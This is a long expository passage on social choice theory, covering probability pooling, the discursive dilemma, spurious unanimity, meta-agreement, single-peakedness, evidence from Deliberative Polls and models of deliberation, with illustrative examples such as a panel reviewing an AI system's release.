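All these results, including Dietrich and List's theorem on judgements, assume that everyone learns the same evidence. When members have private information, external Bayesianity is no longer an appealing requirement for pooling probabilities. If several experts each reach a probability of 0.9 from separate evidence, the group has stronger evidence than any of them and should be more than 90% confident. Dietrich and List recommend *multiplicative pooling* for such groups. In its simplest form, the group multiplies the members' probabilities for each state and rescales the results, without first raising the probabilities to fractional powers.

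The two members with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 show how the methods differ. The last column gives the result of starting from a group probability of 0.50 and counting each piece of evidence once.

| Who has the evidence | Geometric pooling | Multiplicative pooling | Each piece counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only member 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both have the same evidence | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
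| Each has separate evidence of equal strength | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Geometric pooling underweights private evidence, and multiplicative pooling counts shared evidence twice. No other formula that uses only the members' probabilities can get every row right, because those probabilities are the same in the last two rows (0.50 and 0.94) but the correct answers differ. *A Theory Of Bayesian Groups* (Dietrich, 2016) proves this impossibility in general.

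The conflict disappears if the evidence simply rules out some of the states to which the group assigns probabilities, because ruling out a state twice is the same as ruling it out once. Any geometric rule that gives every member a positive weight can then handle both shared and private evidence. In principle, a group could always meet this condition by assigning probabilities to the possible evidence as well as to the claims it cares about. But as Dietrich notes, real groups can form joint opinions on only a few events.

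Sharing evidence before pooling is more practical, and is one of the main purposes of deliberation. Once all members have the same evidence, external Bayesianity is a reasonable requirement. A group that has shared only part of its evidence fits neither method well. In *Support for geometric pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart identify conditions under which geometric pooling matches the ideal of an observer who treats the members' opinions as evidence, but they call them restrictive.

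### When members change their minds through argument

Ben changed Cleo's ranking with his point about millions of users, though he reported no new measurement. The theory fits cases like this badly because it assumes that group members have already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they accept. Under that assumption, an argument that only points out a consequence of their views cannot change their judgements. Real people often overlook such consequences, or have never considered the question. Cozic and Roy summarise work by Daniel Hoek and Richard Bradley, who reject the view that deliberation is an exchange of information and propose a model built around questions and answers.

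Sometimes an argument works like shared evidence. If it convinces the whole climate panel that *if a then b* is true, the panel has good reason to want the same verdict whether it revises directly or votes again. More often, people disagree about how strong an argument is. Genest's result assumes that the members agree on the likelihood of the data, and without that agreement the group has no single factor by which to update its opinion. Suppose one member of a two-person group thinks an argument should multiply the odds by four and the other thinks it should leave them unchanged. Geometric pooling with equal weights would then double the group's odds. That is a sensible compromise, but external Bayesianity neither requires nor forbids it. The group's old opinion and the argument do not together determine a new opinion, so the group has to pool its members' new opinions.

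## When may a rule override unanimous agreement?

Arrow's theorem, the theorem on persuasion and many results on judgement aggregation require a rule to respect unanimous agreement in some form. This requirement can conflict with another reasonable one, that a group's decision should follow from its own findings.

Suppose three reviewers have to decide whether a company may release an AI system. Company policy allows release only if the system is secure, accurate and lawful.

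| | Secure | Accurate | Lawful | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reviewer 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three reviewers oppose release, but each criterion has the support of two of them. If the panel votes on the criteria and then applies the policy, it will approve a system that every reviewer would reject. List and Pettit's three employees, who all opposed buying the safety device, were in the same position. Nehring's *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (2005) describes a court with this pattern of opinions on duty, negligence and causation. In the title, a "Paretian" respects unanimous preferences, and a "rational" wants group decisions to rest on reasons.

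The pattern is uncommon even in a panel this small. If every reviewer has the same chance of accepting each criterion, and all these judgements are independent, it arises at most 2% of the time.

### Voting on the reasons or on the verdict

A group using the *premise-based procedure* votes on each reason and deduces its decision from the results. A group using the *conclusion-based procedure* votes only on the decision. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List connects each procedure with a view of democracy. The premise-based procedure suits people who think a group owes the public a coherent set of reasons for what it does. The conclusion-based procedure suits those who think a diverse society should settle only what to do, because its members may never agree on why. For example, citizens can all endorse human rights while disagreeing about where those rights come from, and an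 official answer would alienate some of them for no clear gain.

The procedures can disagree often. Suppose each member of a large group independently has a chance of between 50% and 79% of accepting each of three necessary criteria. Each criterion will then almost certainly have majority support, even though most members reject at least one. Conflicts with unanimity are much rarer than these conflicts with a majority, because a large group is seldom unanimous.

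List also gives an example in which any one of three reasons is enough to justify protecting a natural habitat. Three legislators all want to protect it, one for scientific, one for religious and one for economic reasons. Each reason loses by two votes to one, so under the premise-based procedure the habitat gets no protection.

### The impossibility of a Paretian rational

The release panel could avoid overriding a unanimous judgement by requiring more than two thirds of the votes for each criterion. If all three criteria pass, fewer than a third of the members reject each one, so at least one member accepts them all and favours release. With *K* necessary criteria, each needs more than 1 − 1/*K* of the votes. In a panel of ten, seven votes for each of the three criteria would be enough. A panel of three would need all three votes for each criterion, so any reviewer could block release by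 rejecting one.

This remedy works because every criterion is necessary. Nehring proves that many other policies have no acceptable remedy. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Members and the group answer yes or no on each criterion. The criteria are logically independent, so any combination of answers is possible.
- A fixed policy turns the answers into a yes-or-no decision. Accepting a further criterion never turns approval into rejection, and each criterion sometimes makes a difference.
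- The group's answers satisfy independence and monotonicity, and a unanimous answer on a criterion stands.

A rule is *Pareto consistent* if the group adopts any decision that all its members favour. When no single criterion is necessary or sufficient for approval, only a dictatorship is Pareto consistent, unless the policy is especially simple. For example, majority voting on each criterion is Pareto consistent if the policy requires two criteria out of three, or if it requires either *a* and *b* or *c* and *d*. A policy that requires two criteria out of four is not simple enough, and neither is any policy with five or more criteria, none of which is necessary or sufficient on its own.

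The two-out-of-four policy shows why. Add *transparent* as a fourth criterion, and suppose a panel of six counts its members equally.

1. All six accept *secure*. Two of them also accept *accurate*, another two *lawful* and the last two *transparent*. Everyone finds two criteria met and favours release, so two votes must be enough to carry at least one of the last three criteria. Suppose it is *accurate*.
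2. Now all six accept *accurate*, and two each accept *secure*, *lawful* and *transparent*. By the same reasoning, two votes must be enough for one of these three. Suppose it is *lawful*.
3. Finally, three members accept only *accurate* and the other three accept only *lawful*. Everyone finds just one criterion met and opposes release. But each of the two criteria has more than enough votes, so the panel accepts both and approves the system.

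The general proof uses sets of members instead of vote counts. When no criterion is necessary or sufficient, a Pareto-consistent rule must treat all criteria alike, and treat acceptance and rejection alike. A non-dictatorial rule of this kind works only if every minimal set of answers that settles the decision contains at most two answers. Under the two-out-of-four policy, it takes three rejections to settle the decision against release, so only a dictatorship can work.

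Making one criterion necessary helps only a little. If the policy requires *secure* and any two of four other criteria, one member would still have to decide those four alone. Dividing the criteria among experts can also override unanimous agreement. Suppose release requires only that the system be secure and lawful. An engineer decides whether it is secure, and a lawyer decides whether it is lawful. If the engineer thinks the system is secure but unlawful, and the lawyer thinks it is lawful but insecure, both oppose release, but the panel approves it because each expert finds that the criterion they decide is met.

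Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, prove a related theorem that applies even when the premises do not fully determine the conclusion. If the premises have rich enough logical connections, a rule that decides each premise separately and respects unanimity on every proposition must let one member dictate the premises.

A group can escape the impossibility by letting its answer on one criterion depend on votes about others. Under the *maxmin rule*, it adopts the consistent set of answers whose least popular answer has the most support. This rule never overrides a unanimous verdict. But in one of Nehring's examples, two of seven judges come to accept that a defendant had a duty of care, and the court reverses its finding that the defendant was negligent, even though no judge has changed their mind about negligence.

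A looser policy may also help. Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Justifiable group choice*, find that a group can sometimes justify a majority decision with separate votes on the criteria if there is a gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions for that decision. A company could create such a gap by specifying when it must release a system and when it must not, and leaving the cases in between to the panel's discretion.

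### Whose interests are at stake?

Nehring thinks that whether reasons or unanimity should take priority depends on whom the decision is for. In one example, two investors consider a project that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. The project is worth funding if its chance of success is above 10%.

| | First event | Second event | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
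| Investor 1 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Investor 2 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Average for each event | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Both investors would refuse, but the averages for the two events imply that they should invest. Nehring thinks the case for respecting their refusal is strong if the money is their own. Their disagreement need not mean either is irrational, and even if it did, people have a right to make their own mistakes.

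The answer changes if they are trustees investing for a child. Their preferences then have no weight of their own, and their judgements matter only as evidence. Nehring argues that if the evidence about the two events is separate, it shouldn't matter which trustee doubts which event, so the group may rightly override a verdict that both share. Oddly, this means that either trustee acting alone should refuse to invest, but the two together should invest, although neither knows anything the other doesn't. Nehring's tentative explanation is that joint responsibility creates a group agent distinct from its members.

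The release panel resembles the trustees, since it acts for the system's users. But that doesn't justify approving the system, because counting votes as acceptances discards the reviewers' doubts. If the panel treats two votes out of three as a probability of two thirds, and the criteria are independent, the chance that the system meets all three is 8/27, or about 30%. A company that insists on all three should not release it. Using probabilities can still lead to a conflict with unanimity, as in the investors' case. Nehring also constructs a decision about six events for which no method avoids such a conflict if it treats members alike and pools their probabilities for each event separately.

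### Agreement for opposite reasons

The reviewers disagree about the facts but want the same thing. People can also agree on an action only because their beliefs and values are both opposed. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a richer, fast-changing neighbour. Two groups in the country both want the bridge. One wants the traditional way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to end it. The other treasures that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. The figures below are illustrative and assume that everyone values not building the bridge at 0.

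| | Modernisers | Traditionalists |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the old way of life disappears | +10 | −10 |
| Value if little changes | +1 | +1 |
| Their estimate of the chance that it disappears | 80% | 5% |
| Expected value on their own estimate | +8.2 | +0.45 |
| Expected value if both estimate 50% | +5.5 | −4.5 |

If discussion brings both groups to an estimate of 50%, the traditionalists turn against the bridge, ending the agreement. The same happens at any shared estimate above 1/11, or about 9%. If the modernisers instead adopt the traditionalists' estimate of 5%, everyone still wants the bridge.

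In other cases, no shared estimate would preserve the agreement. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two countries that both want a war because each expects to win. If winning is worth 10 to each side and losing is worth −10, any shared estimate of who will win that makes war attractive to one side makes it unattractive to the other.

People can also agree on a voting rule this way. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes voters who must choose a rule for deciding on an amendment. Supporters and opponents of the amendment each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side, so everyone welcomes a two-thirds rule. The paper therefore evaluates voting rules using the same set of possible beliefs for everyone.

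### Should a group discount such agreement?

Mongin argues from three premises that spurious unanimity does not bind an impartial observer who has to judge which option is better for society:

1. The observer should have reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. People's preferences are not in themselves such a reason.
3. The observer may draw only on people's preferences and their reasons for them.

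If the modernisers' reasons conflict with the traditionalists', the observer has no basis for choosing between them and so no reason to endorse or oppose the bridge.

Accountability supports the first premise. A panel that approves a system has to explain its decision to the people who will use it, and "we agreed, but for contradictory reasons" is a poor explanation. But the habitat example suggests that a decision can be defensible without a shared reason, since the legislators could truthfully tell the public that each of them had found a sufficient reason to protect the habitat. Mongin's definition seems too wide because it covers any agreement in which people's reasons differ. The traditionalists would withdraw their support if they accepted the modernisers' forecast, whereas a legislator who accepted a colleague's reason for protecting the habitat would just have another reason to support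 it.

One reply to the second premise appeals to respect for persons. When a choice affects only the people making it, the fact that they all want something is a reason to let them have it, whatever their motives. Mongin answers by distinguishing what people decide from what they prefer. A unanimous decision can be legitimate because the people have the right to make it, even if an observer has no reason to think it a good one. Mongin concedes that spurious agreement creates some difficulty for this democratic principle, but he does not think it is enough to call the principle into question. His argument therefore does not refute Adachi and colleagues' defence of weak Pareto, which appeals to popular sovereignty.

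The third premise requires someone to find out what people's reasons are and decide whether they conflict. Mongin admits that this decision depends on how one defines a reason. In the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, two people agree spuriously on infinitely many choices if their probabilities differ at all and they rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite ways. A designer with the power to ignore such agreement could therefore ignore a great deal of what people want. It would be safer to limit the designer to telling people where their reasons conflict and asking them again. In the bridge example, the builders could publish both forecasts before a final vote.

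Mongin also applies the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose the bridge is certain to end the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. "Cynics" want only the first effect and "sentimentalists" only the second, but each group accepts the bridge because it cares more about the effect it wants than the one it doesn't. Mongin thinks the observer need not endorse their agreement. The argument is less convincing here, because many ordinary compromises have the same form and neither group has made a mistake that discussion could correct.

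An impossibility theorem gives a separate argument for discounting unanimity. If members have different probabilities and values, and the group's preferences, like each member's, must come from a single set of probabilities and values, then respecting every unanimous preference leads to dictatorship. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar result for much more general kinds of preference. Mongin notes that the original proof relies on applying the unanimity condition to at least one spurious agreement. Someone who values unanimity more than coherence could instead drop the requirement on the group's preferences.

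### Unanimity before and after discussion

Agreement can mislead even when people have the same values, if they have not shared what they know. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn and put it back, without seeing what the other draws. 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Suppose both people draw white, and each is asked whether the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so they agree that "even" has only a 10% chance, although the number is in fact two. Once they hear each other's answers, both can work out that the other drew white, and they become certain that the number is even.

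Unanimity before discussion therefore deserves little weight when members have private information. Nehring makes the same point about projects that everyone opposes on their own information but would support if they pooled it. For this reason, Nehring's defence of unanimity assumes that deliberation is already over. However, a single exchange of opinions may not be enough. Mongin conjectures that, for any fixed number of rounds, agreement would still mislead in some cases.

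Agreement after discussion deserves more weight if it results from shared evidence, but it can also come from conformity, which is why Elster trusted a decision more when a minority opposed it. On the release panel, if each reviewer shows the others the fault they found, all three may conclude that the system fails all three criteria, and their opposition to release will then rest on shared reasons. If each reviewer instead gives way on the one criterion where the other two disagree with them, all three will conclude that the system meets every criterion and unanimously favour release, without any new evidence that it is secure, accurate or lawful.

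## Does deliberation make judgements easier to aggregate?

The impossibility theorems require a rule to handle every possible profile, including some that may be rare among people who have discussed a question. If discussion reliably prevented the troublesome profiles, a group could choose a rule that works well on the rest. The political scientist William Riker, who argued that the theorems make election results meaningless, accepted part of this reasoning. List reports that Riker agreed that voters who share a view of the political dimension avoid majority cycles, but expected this only on "issues of minor importance".

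### Agreeing on what an issue is about

John Dryzek and Christian List set out a more hopeful view in 2003. They did not expect discussion to make people unanimous. They argued that people who discuss a decision have to give reasons that others can accept, and that this helps them find out what they disagree about. List calls the result *meta-agreement*. He breaks the argument into three steps:

1. Discussion leads people to see the decision in terms of one common dimension, such as the economy versus the environment.
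2. They come to agree on where each option lies along it.
3. Each person picks a favourite position and likes options less the further they lie from it.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a choice between coal, natural gas and wind power. Participants learn that coal is cheap but dirty, that wind is clean but expensive, and that gas is in between on both. The resulting profile is single-peaked, with gas in the middle. Participants may still disagree about which option is best, but someone who favours wind will now put gas second and coal last.

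With three options and no ties, a profile is single-peaked exactly when at least one option is nobody's last choice. Before their discussion, Ada, Ben and Cleo each ranked a different policy last. Afterwards nobody ranked *balance* last, so their profile was single-peaked, although nobody's first choice had changed.

### Why the median favourite protects persuaders

Suppose a profile is single-peaked and the group has an odd number of members. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the members' favourites are arranged along the line, the middle one beats every other option in a majority vote. Against an option further to the right, for example, the median member and everyone whose favourite lies further left form a majority in support of it. The group can therefore find this option by voting on options two at a time, without having to say what the line is.

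The median rule also satisfies NNRD, the axiom that a rule must not leave every successful persuader worse off. Let the group have 2*k* + 1 members, let *m* be the outcome before the discussion, and let *p* be the persuader's favourite. Suppose that *p* is at *m* or to its right; the case where *p* is to the left is symmetric. One other member now adopts the persuader's ranking.

1. The outcome cannot move left. At most *k* favourites lay to the left of *m* before. The convert's favourite is now *p*, which is not to the left of *m*, so there are still at most *k*.
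2. The outcome cannot pass *p*. At least *k* + 1 favourites lay at *m* or to its left, and therefore at *p* or to its left. The convert's new favourite is *p* itself, so there are still at least *k* + 1.
3. The new outcome therefore lies between *m* and *p*, or at one of them. The persuader likes options more the closer they come to *p* from that side, so the persuader is no worse off.

Several people may also convert at once, to different persuaders. If the outcome moves right, from *m* to *m′*, then more people's favourites must now lie at *m′* or further right. At least one convert's favourite must have moved into that range, so whoever persuaded that convert prefers *m′* to *m*. The earlier argument about strategy-proof rules covers partial persuasion, as long as everyone's ranking still fits the same line.

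The median rule treats members alike and never chooses an option that everyone likes less than another. So the conflict that Adachi and colleagues found disappears on single-peaked profiles, but a single exception can bring it back. Suppose a panel of five always takes the median along the line *answer*, *balance*, *decline*.

| Ranking | Members before discussion | Members after discussion |
|---|---|---|
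| answer, balance, decline | 3 | 2 |
| balance, decline, answer | 1 | 1 |
| decline, answer, balance | 1 | 2 |
| Median favourite | answer | balance |

Before the discussion, four of the five rankings fit the line. The member whose ranking does not fit then persuades another member, and gets their last choice instead of their second. Majority voting cannot settle the choice either, because the majority preferences after the discussion form a cycle.

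### More than one dimension

Cleo's original ranking, *decline, answer, balance*, was coherent because it reflected two separate concerns, one about politics and one about weak arguments. When options differ in two ways, there may be no median to choose.

Suppose the options are points on a plane, each member prefers points closer to their favourite, and the favourites of three members form a triangle. Any point lies off at least one side of this triangle. The two members at the ends of that side would both prefer a point slightly closer to it and can outvote the third, so every point loses to some other point. Chung and Duggan recall that Charles Plott proved in 1967 that, with several dimensions, every option can almost always be beaten by another in a majority vote. Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield later showed that majority preferences then typically cycle through the whole space,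 so whoever sets the order of the votes can lead the group from any option to any other.

A group could instead take the median on each dimension separately. This still protects a persuader whose favourite others adopt, since on every dimension the outcome moves towards that favourite or stays put. But it can violate weak Pareto. Suppose three members are setting funding for three projects on a scale from 0 to 1, and each wants a different project at 1 and the others at 0. The median for every project is 0, so the group funds nothing, which is a distance of 1 from each member's favourite. All three members would prefer to fund each project at one third, which is a distance of 0.82 from each favourite.

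Profiles can avoid cycles without being single-peaked. List mentions a weaker condition from the economist Amartya Sen: any three options include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. This condition requires no common dimension, but it is harder to explain why discussion would bring it about.

### How much people have to agree on

Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that agreeing on a dimension is much more demanding than it sounds. If everyone cared only about one value, such as productivity, they would all want the most productive option. To disagree along a single dimension, they need two opposed values, such as productivity and fairness. They have to agree on which values are at stake, what the words for them mean, and what each policy would lead to. Ranking the options by one value must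 also give the exact reverse of ranking them by the other. Ottonelli and Porello conclude that such meta-agreement may be even harder to reach than agreement on what to do, and that it leaves little room for pluralism.

Even all this agreement may not be enough. Suppose everyone accepts these illustrative scores for the three sources of energy.

| | Cheapness | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10 | 0 |
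| Gas | 3 | 3 |
| Wind | 0 | 10 |

People who care only about cost rank coal first, then gas, then wind. People who care only about cleanliness rank them in the opposite order. But someone who cares about both, and slightly more about cleanliness, ranks wind first, coal second and gas last, because gas does poorly on both. Each source is now somebody's last choice, so the profile is not single-peaked. According to Ottonelli and Porello, defenders of the three-step argument would have to call this third person irrational. That seems wrong, since the person has weighed two values and judged the middle option a bad compromise.

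These objections are most damaging to the claim that discussion makes a profile fully single-peaked. Discussion might still make more of the rankings single-peaked along a shared ordering of the options, even if people agree only in part. This could also happen without any meta-agreement, if people copy the rankings of politicians they identify with.

### Evidence from Deliberative Polls

List and colleagues tested the weaker claim with data from nine Deliberative Polls, in which participants ranked three to five options per issue, on thirteen issues in total, before and after a weekend of discussion. They measured closeness to single-peakedness as *S* = *m*/*n*, where *n* is the number of participants and *m* is the largest number whose rankings fit a common line. Ada, Ben and Cleo's panel would score 2/3 before its discussion and 1 after it.

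The measure cannot fall to zero. Any line fits 2^(*k*−1) of the *k*! possible rankings of *k* options, so some line always fits at least that share of a group whose rankings have no ties. The minimum is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five.

The researchers expected discussion to make less difference on high-salience issues, meaning those the public had already talked about a great deal.

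| Salience | Issues | Mean *S* before | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

*S* rose by an average of 0.101 across the thirteen issues, and the change was statistically significant on nine of them by a rough test. The test was rough because *S* has no known sampling distribution and the best-fitting line often changed during the weekend.

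*S* did not generally rise on the three high-salience issues, and it fell on two of them. These issues were the future of the British monarchy, the Australian referendum on becoming a republic, and the airport in New Haven, Connecticut. List and colleagues suggest that earlier public discussion had already structured these opinions, but the figures are only weak evidence for this. All three issues had three options, so the minimum possible *S* was 0.667. The average of 0.751 was not far above that, and *S* could still have risen considerably.

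The increases elsewhere did not come from people agreeing on what to do. Participants' first choices became more concentrated on the same options on only four of the thirteen issues, and concentration fell slightly on average. A single-peaked profile can also consist of two hostile camps at opposite ends of a line, so it need not be moderate.

Learning seems to have played a part. For the ten issues with suitable data, List and colleagues divided participants by how well they answered factual questions after the weekend. *S* rose by 0.147 among the better informed and by 0.052 among the rest. On the high-salience issues, it rose by 0.081 in the first group and fell by 0.106 in the second. These differences count against the idea that participants were merely copying politicians, although people who end up well informed may differ from others in many ways. In an experiment in New Haven, half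 the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed sharing tax revenue first. The results suggested that most of the increase came from the discussions at the event, not from anything participants had read or heard beforehand.

Nine of the study's thirteen issues concerned electricity supply in Texas, so its evidence is narrow. Groups also remained far from single-peaked after the discussion. On the low-salience issues, *S* then averaged about 0.63, which means that more than a third of participants did not fit even the best line. The proof that the median rule protects persuaders works only if everyone fits the line.

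A higher *S* makes cycles less likely, but large groups may gain little. List points out that the usual estimates of how often cycles occur assume all rankings are equally likely. If some of the six rankings of three options are even slightly more likely than others, in a suitable pattern, the probability of a cycle approaches zero as the group grows. Small panels have more to gain, but the study measured *S* across whole polls.

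### Simulated discussions

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, used computer simulations to study how discussion changes rankings. Discussion tended to bring groups closer to single-plateaued profiles, which resemble single-peaked ones but allow a member to have several tied favourites next to one another. When members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, however, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences rather than remove them.

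Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, describes the model and repeats part of the study. Members announce their rankings one at a time. After each announcement, every other member adopts the ranking *r* that minimises

*b* × (distance from own ranking to *r*)² + (1 − *b*) × (distance from announced ranking to *r*)²

where *b* is the member's bias towards their own opinion. Sahrani simulated groups of 51 members with three options and no ties, running 100 discussions at each level of bias. When *b* was below about 0.73, no cycles remained. Between about 0.73 and 0.85, under one of three ways of measuring distance, discussion could create cycles in groups that had started without any.

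The formula suggests why. Under that measure, the distance between two rankings depends on the number of pairs of options on which they disagree.

| Pairs on which the rankings disagree | Listener moves if *b* is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 5/6 |

When *b* is between 3/4 and 5/6, members respond only to people who disagree with them about everything. Any two of Ada, Ben and Cleo's original rankings disagree on only two pairs, so nobody on their panel would move and the cycle would remain. In a larger group, people keep abandoning rankings whose exact opposites have support. Sahrani found that three rankings always remained in this range, and they can form the same cycle as Ada, Ben and Cleo's.

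This looks more like a flaw in the model than a danger in real discussions. People are usually more open to those whose views are close to their own, and List reviews another model with this assumption. But this explanation covers only the version without ties, and Rafiee Rad and Roy also studied members who were indifferent between options.

Sahrani also built another model, which adapts the statistician Morris DeGroot's account of how opinions spread. In each round, people replace their opinions with an average of everyone's, weighted by how much they trust each person. To represent meta-agreement, Sahrani applied this both to people's views on policies and to their beliefs about where candidates stand.

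To test the model, Sahrani used data from America in One Room, a deliberative event for a representative sample of US voters. Only 247 of the 523 participants had complete data. The model predicted individuals' final opinions less accurately than assuming that nobody had changed their mind. It did better on the average opinion of people who had started with similar views, but only for the first three or four rounds. After that, it made everyone's predicted opinions too similar.

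The event had not collected rankings of candidates, so Sahrani invented candidates and assumed people preferred those whose views they believed were closest to their own. In 1,000 simulations, closeness to single-peakedness rose quickly and then levelled off. This is weak evidence about real discussion, since repeated averaging makes opinions more alike almost by construction. Sahrani concludes that the model is too simple and that its later rounds produce more orderly profiles than the participants' real opinions do.

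A theorem in the thesis covers discussions that turn any starting profile into a new one in a predictable way, as List's transformation functions do. Such a discussion and the vote that follows it together form one social choice rule, which takes the starting rankings and returns a winner. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three options can win, this rule is either dictatorial or open to manipulation. So unless the rule is dictatorial, somebody could sometimes gain by lying in the discussion, even if the discussion always produced single-peaked profiles and nobody could gain by lying in the vote.

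A participant can do this by exaggerating. Suppose Ada's true ranking is *answer, balance, decline* and everyone else's is *balance, answer, decline*. In Rafiee Rad and Roy's model, if the others have a bias of 0.6, Ada's honest ranking doesn't change anyone else's. If she claims to rank *decline* above *balance*, the others compromise between her claim and their own views, and adopt her true ranking.

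### Can arguments settle the question?

Chung and Duggan study discussions without a vote, and their main example is a couple choosing a car. In their model, an argument is a standard that ranks all the available positions, and everyone accepts how each argument ranks them. A discussion starts from some position, and people use arguments to replace it with others.

| | Fuel economy | Cost | Performance |
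|---|---|---|---|
| Best | luxury sedan | minivan | sports car |
| Second | minivan | sports car | luxury sedan |
| Worst | sports car | luxury sedan | minivan |

This has the same structure as a majority cycle, with arguments in place of voters. Chung and Duggan compare three kinds of discussion.

In *myopic discussion*, a new position replaces the current one whenever the argument under consideration favours it, whatever people have said before. People can reuse any argument indefinitely, so the couple can move from the sports car to the minivan and then the luxury sedan on fuel economy, back to the sports car on cost, and around again forever. This kind of discussion settles only if there is a position over which no argument favours any other. It can even keep returning to positions that are worse than another position on every argument.

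*Constructive discussion* adds the rule that once people have used an argument to justify a position, they can use it again only for a position that it ranks higher. Chung and Duggan prove that such a discussion always settles on a position that is best according to at least one argument. But the result can depend on the starting position and on the order in which people raise the arguments. Here are three discussions that all start from the luxury sedan.

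| Order of arguments | Car after each argument |
|---|---|
| Cost, performance, fuel economy | minivan, sports car, luxury sedan |
| Performance, fuel economy, cost | sports car, luxury sedan, minivan |
| Fuel economy, cost, performance | luxury sedan, minivan, sports car |

Each discussion ends with the option supported by the last argument raised. The chair could therefore have as much power as someone who sets the order of votes.

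*Debate* follows the same rule, but two participants with opposite preferences take turns choosing the position and the argument. Debate also always settles, and if both participants play as well as they can, the result does not depend on the starting position. If one partner ranks the sports car first, the luxury sedan second and the minivan last, and the other ranks them in reverse, they will end up with the luxury sedan.

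If the first partner proposes the sports car for its performance, the second can reply with the luxury sedan for its fuel economy. That leaves only cost, which leads to the minivan, the first partner's last choice. The first partner does better to start by proposing the minivan on grounds of cost, to use up the argument for it. The second partner then proposes the sports car, likewise to use up the argument for it. That leaves only fuel economy, which favours the luxury sedan.

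The outcome of a debate is a median. If the couple lines up the cars in the order of one partner's preferences and marks the car that each argument most favours, the debate ends at the middle mark. With an even number of arguments there may be two middle marks, and the participant who moves first gets the one they prefer. Chung and Duggan think debate gives its results a stronger democratic justification than the other two kinds of discussion do, because the results are a compromise, at least one argument fully supports them, and they do not depend on where the debate began.

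This result is encouraging, but debate achieves it under favourable conditions. Two people with opposite preferences already disagree along a single dimension, so the model assumes the structure that discussion was supposed to create. The outcome also depends on how the participants count arguments. If the couple splits cost into purchase price, insurance and repairs, and the cars rank the same on each as they did on cost, three of the five arguments favour the minivan and the debate ends with the minivan instead.

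## How close to the best outcome can discussion followed by voting come?

A rule can satisfy NNRD and still select a bad option, as the default rule does when it keeps the option everyone likes least, so discussion and voting can also be judged by how good the chosen option is. On a question of fact, the best option is the correct one. Where people simply want different things, it may be the option that leaves them least dissatisfied in total.

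### Debates that the truth always wins

Perote-Peña and Piggins (2013), in *A model of deliberative and aggregative democracy*, study groups that choose among three options. They assume that the options have a correct ranking and that members' own rankings are judgements about it. A discussion procedure and a voting rule are together *truth-revealing* if they always select the best option, regardless of the group's size and its members' initial views.

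Members split into discussion groups. If people in a group disagree about which of two options is better, those who are right convince the others. Members then form new groups and repeat the process until nobody can persuade anyone else. The vote uses a scoring rule, which gives an option one point for each first place, *s* points for each second place and none for a last place. Plurality voting sets *s* to 0, and the Borda count sets it to 1/2. Antiplurality sets it to 1, so the option that the fewest members rank last wins.

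The result depends on how much people can disagree and still talk to one another.

| Pairs on which people in a group can disagree | Effect of discussion | Scoring rules that always find the best option |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody learns anything | None |
| One | Two rankings remain | Only antiplurality, and only if members meet in the right order |
| Two | Everyone reaches the correct ranking | All except antiplurality |

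Antiplurality fails in the last case because nobody ranks the best or the second-best option last, so the two tie.

To see how the middle case works, suppose the correct ranking is A, B, C and most of a panel of fourteen favour C.

| Ranking | Before discussion | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
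| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the first round, members meet those who share their first choice. B's two supporters, for example, disagree about A and C, and correctly conclude that A is better. In the second round, members meet those who share their last choice, and the four people who rank C last agree that A is better than B. The two remaining camps disagree on two pairs, so the discussion ends. Plurality voting elects C, the worst option, by 10 votes to 4. The Borda count also elects C, by 10 points to A's 9. Antiplurality elects A, which nobody ranks last.

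The final profile is single-peaked with A in the middle, but the median favourite is C. So even when discussion produces the kind of profile on which the median rule protects persuaders, it can still pick the worst option.

If members instead meet first with those who share their last choice and then with those who share their first, each ends up with either the ranking A, B, C or the ranking B, C, A. No scoring rule then works for every starting profile, and antiplurality always elects B. A chair who prefers the second-best option can get it elected by reversing the order of the meetings.

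These results rest on very demanding assumptions, including that one member who is right can convince a thousand who are wrong. A single exception can make the procedure fail. If B's two supporters wrongly conclude that C is better than A, the first round leaves the panel with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Any two of these rankings disagree on two pairs, so the discussion stops there, and antiplurality produces a tie between A and C.

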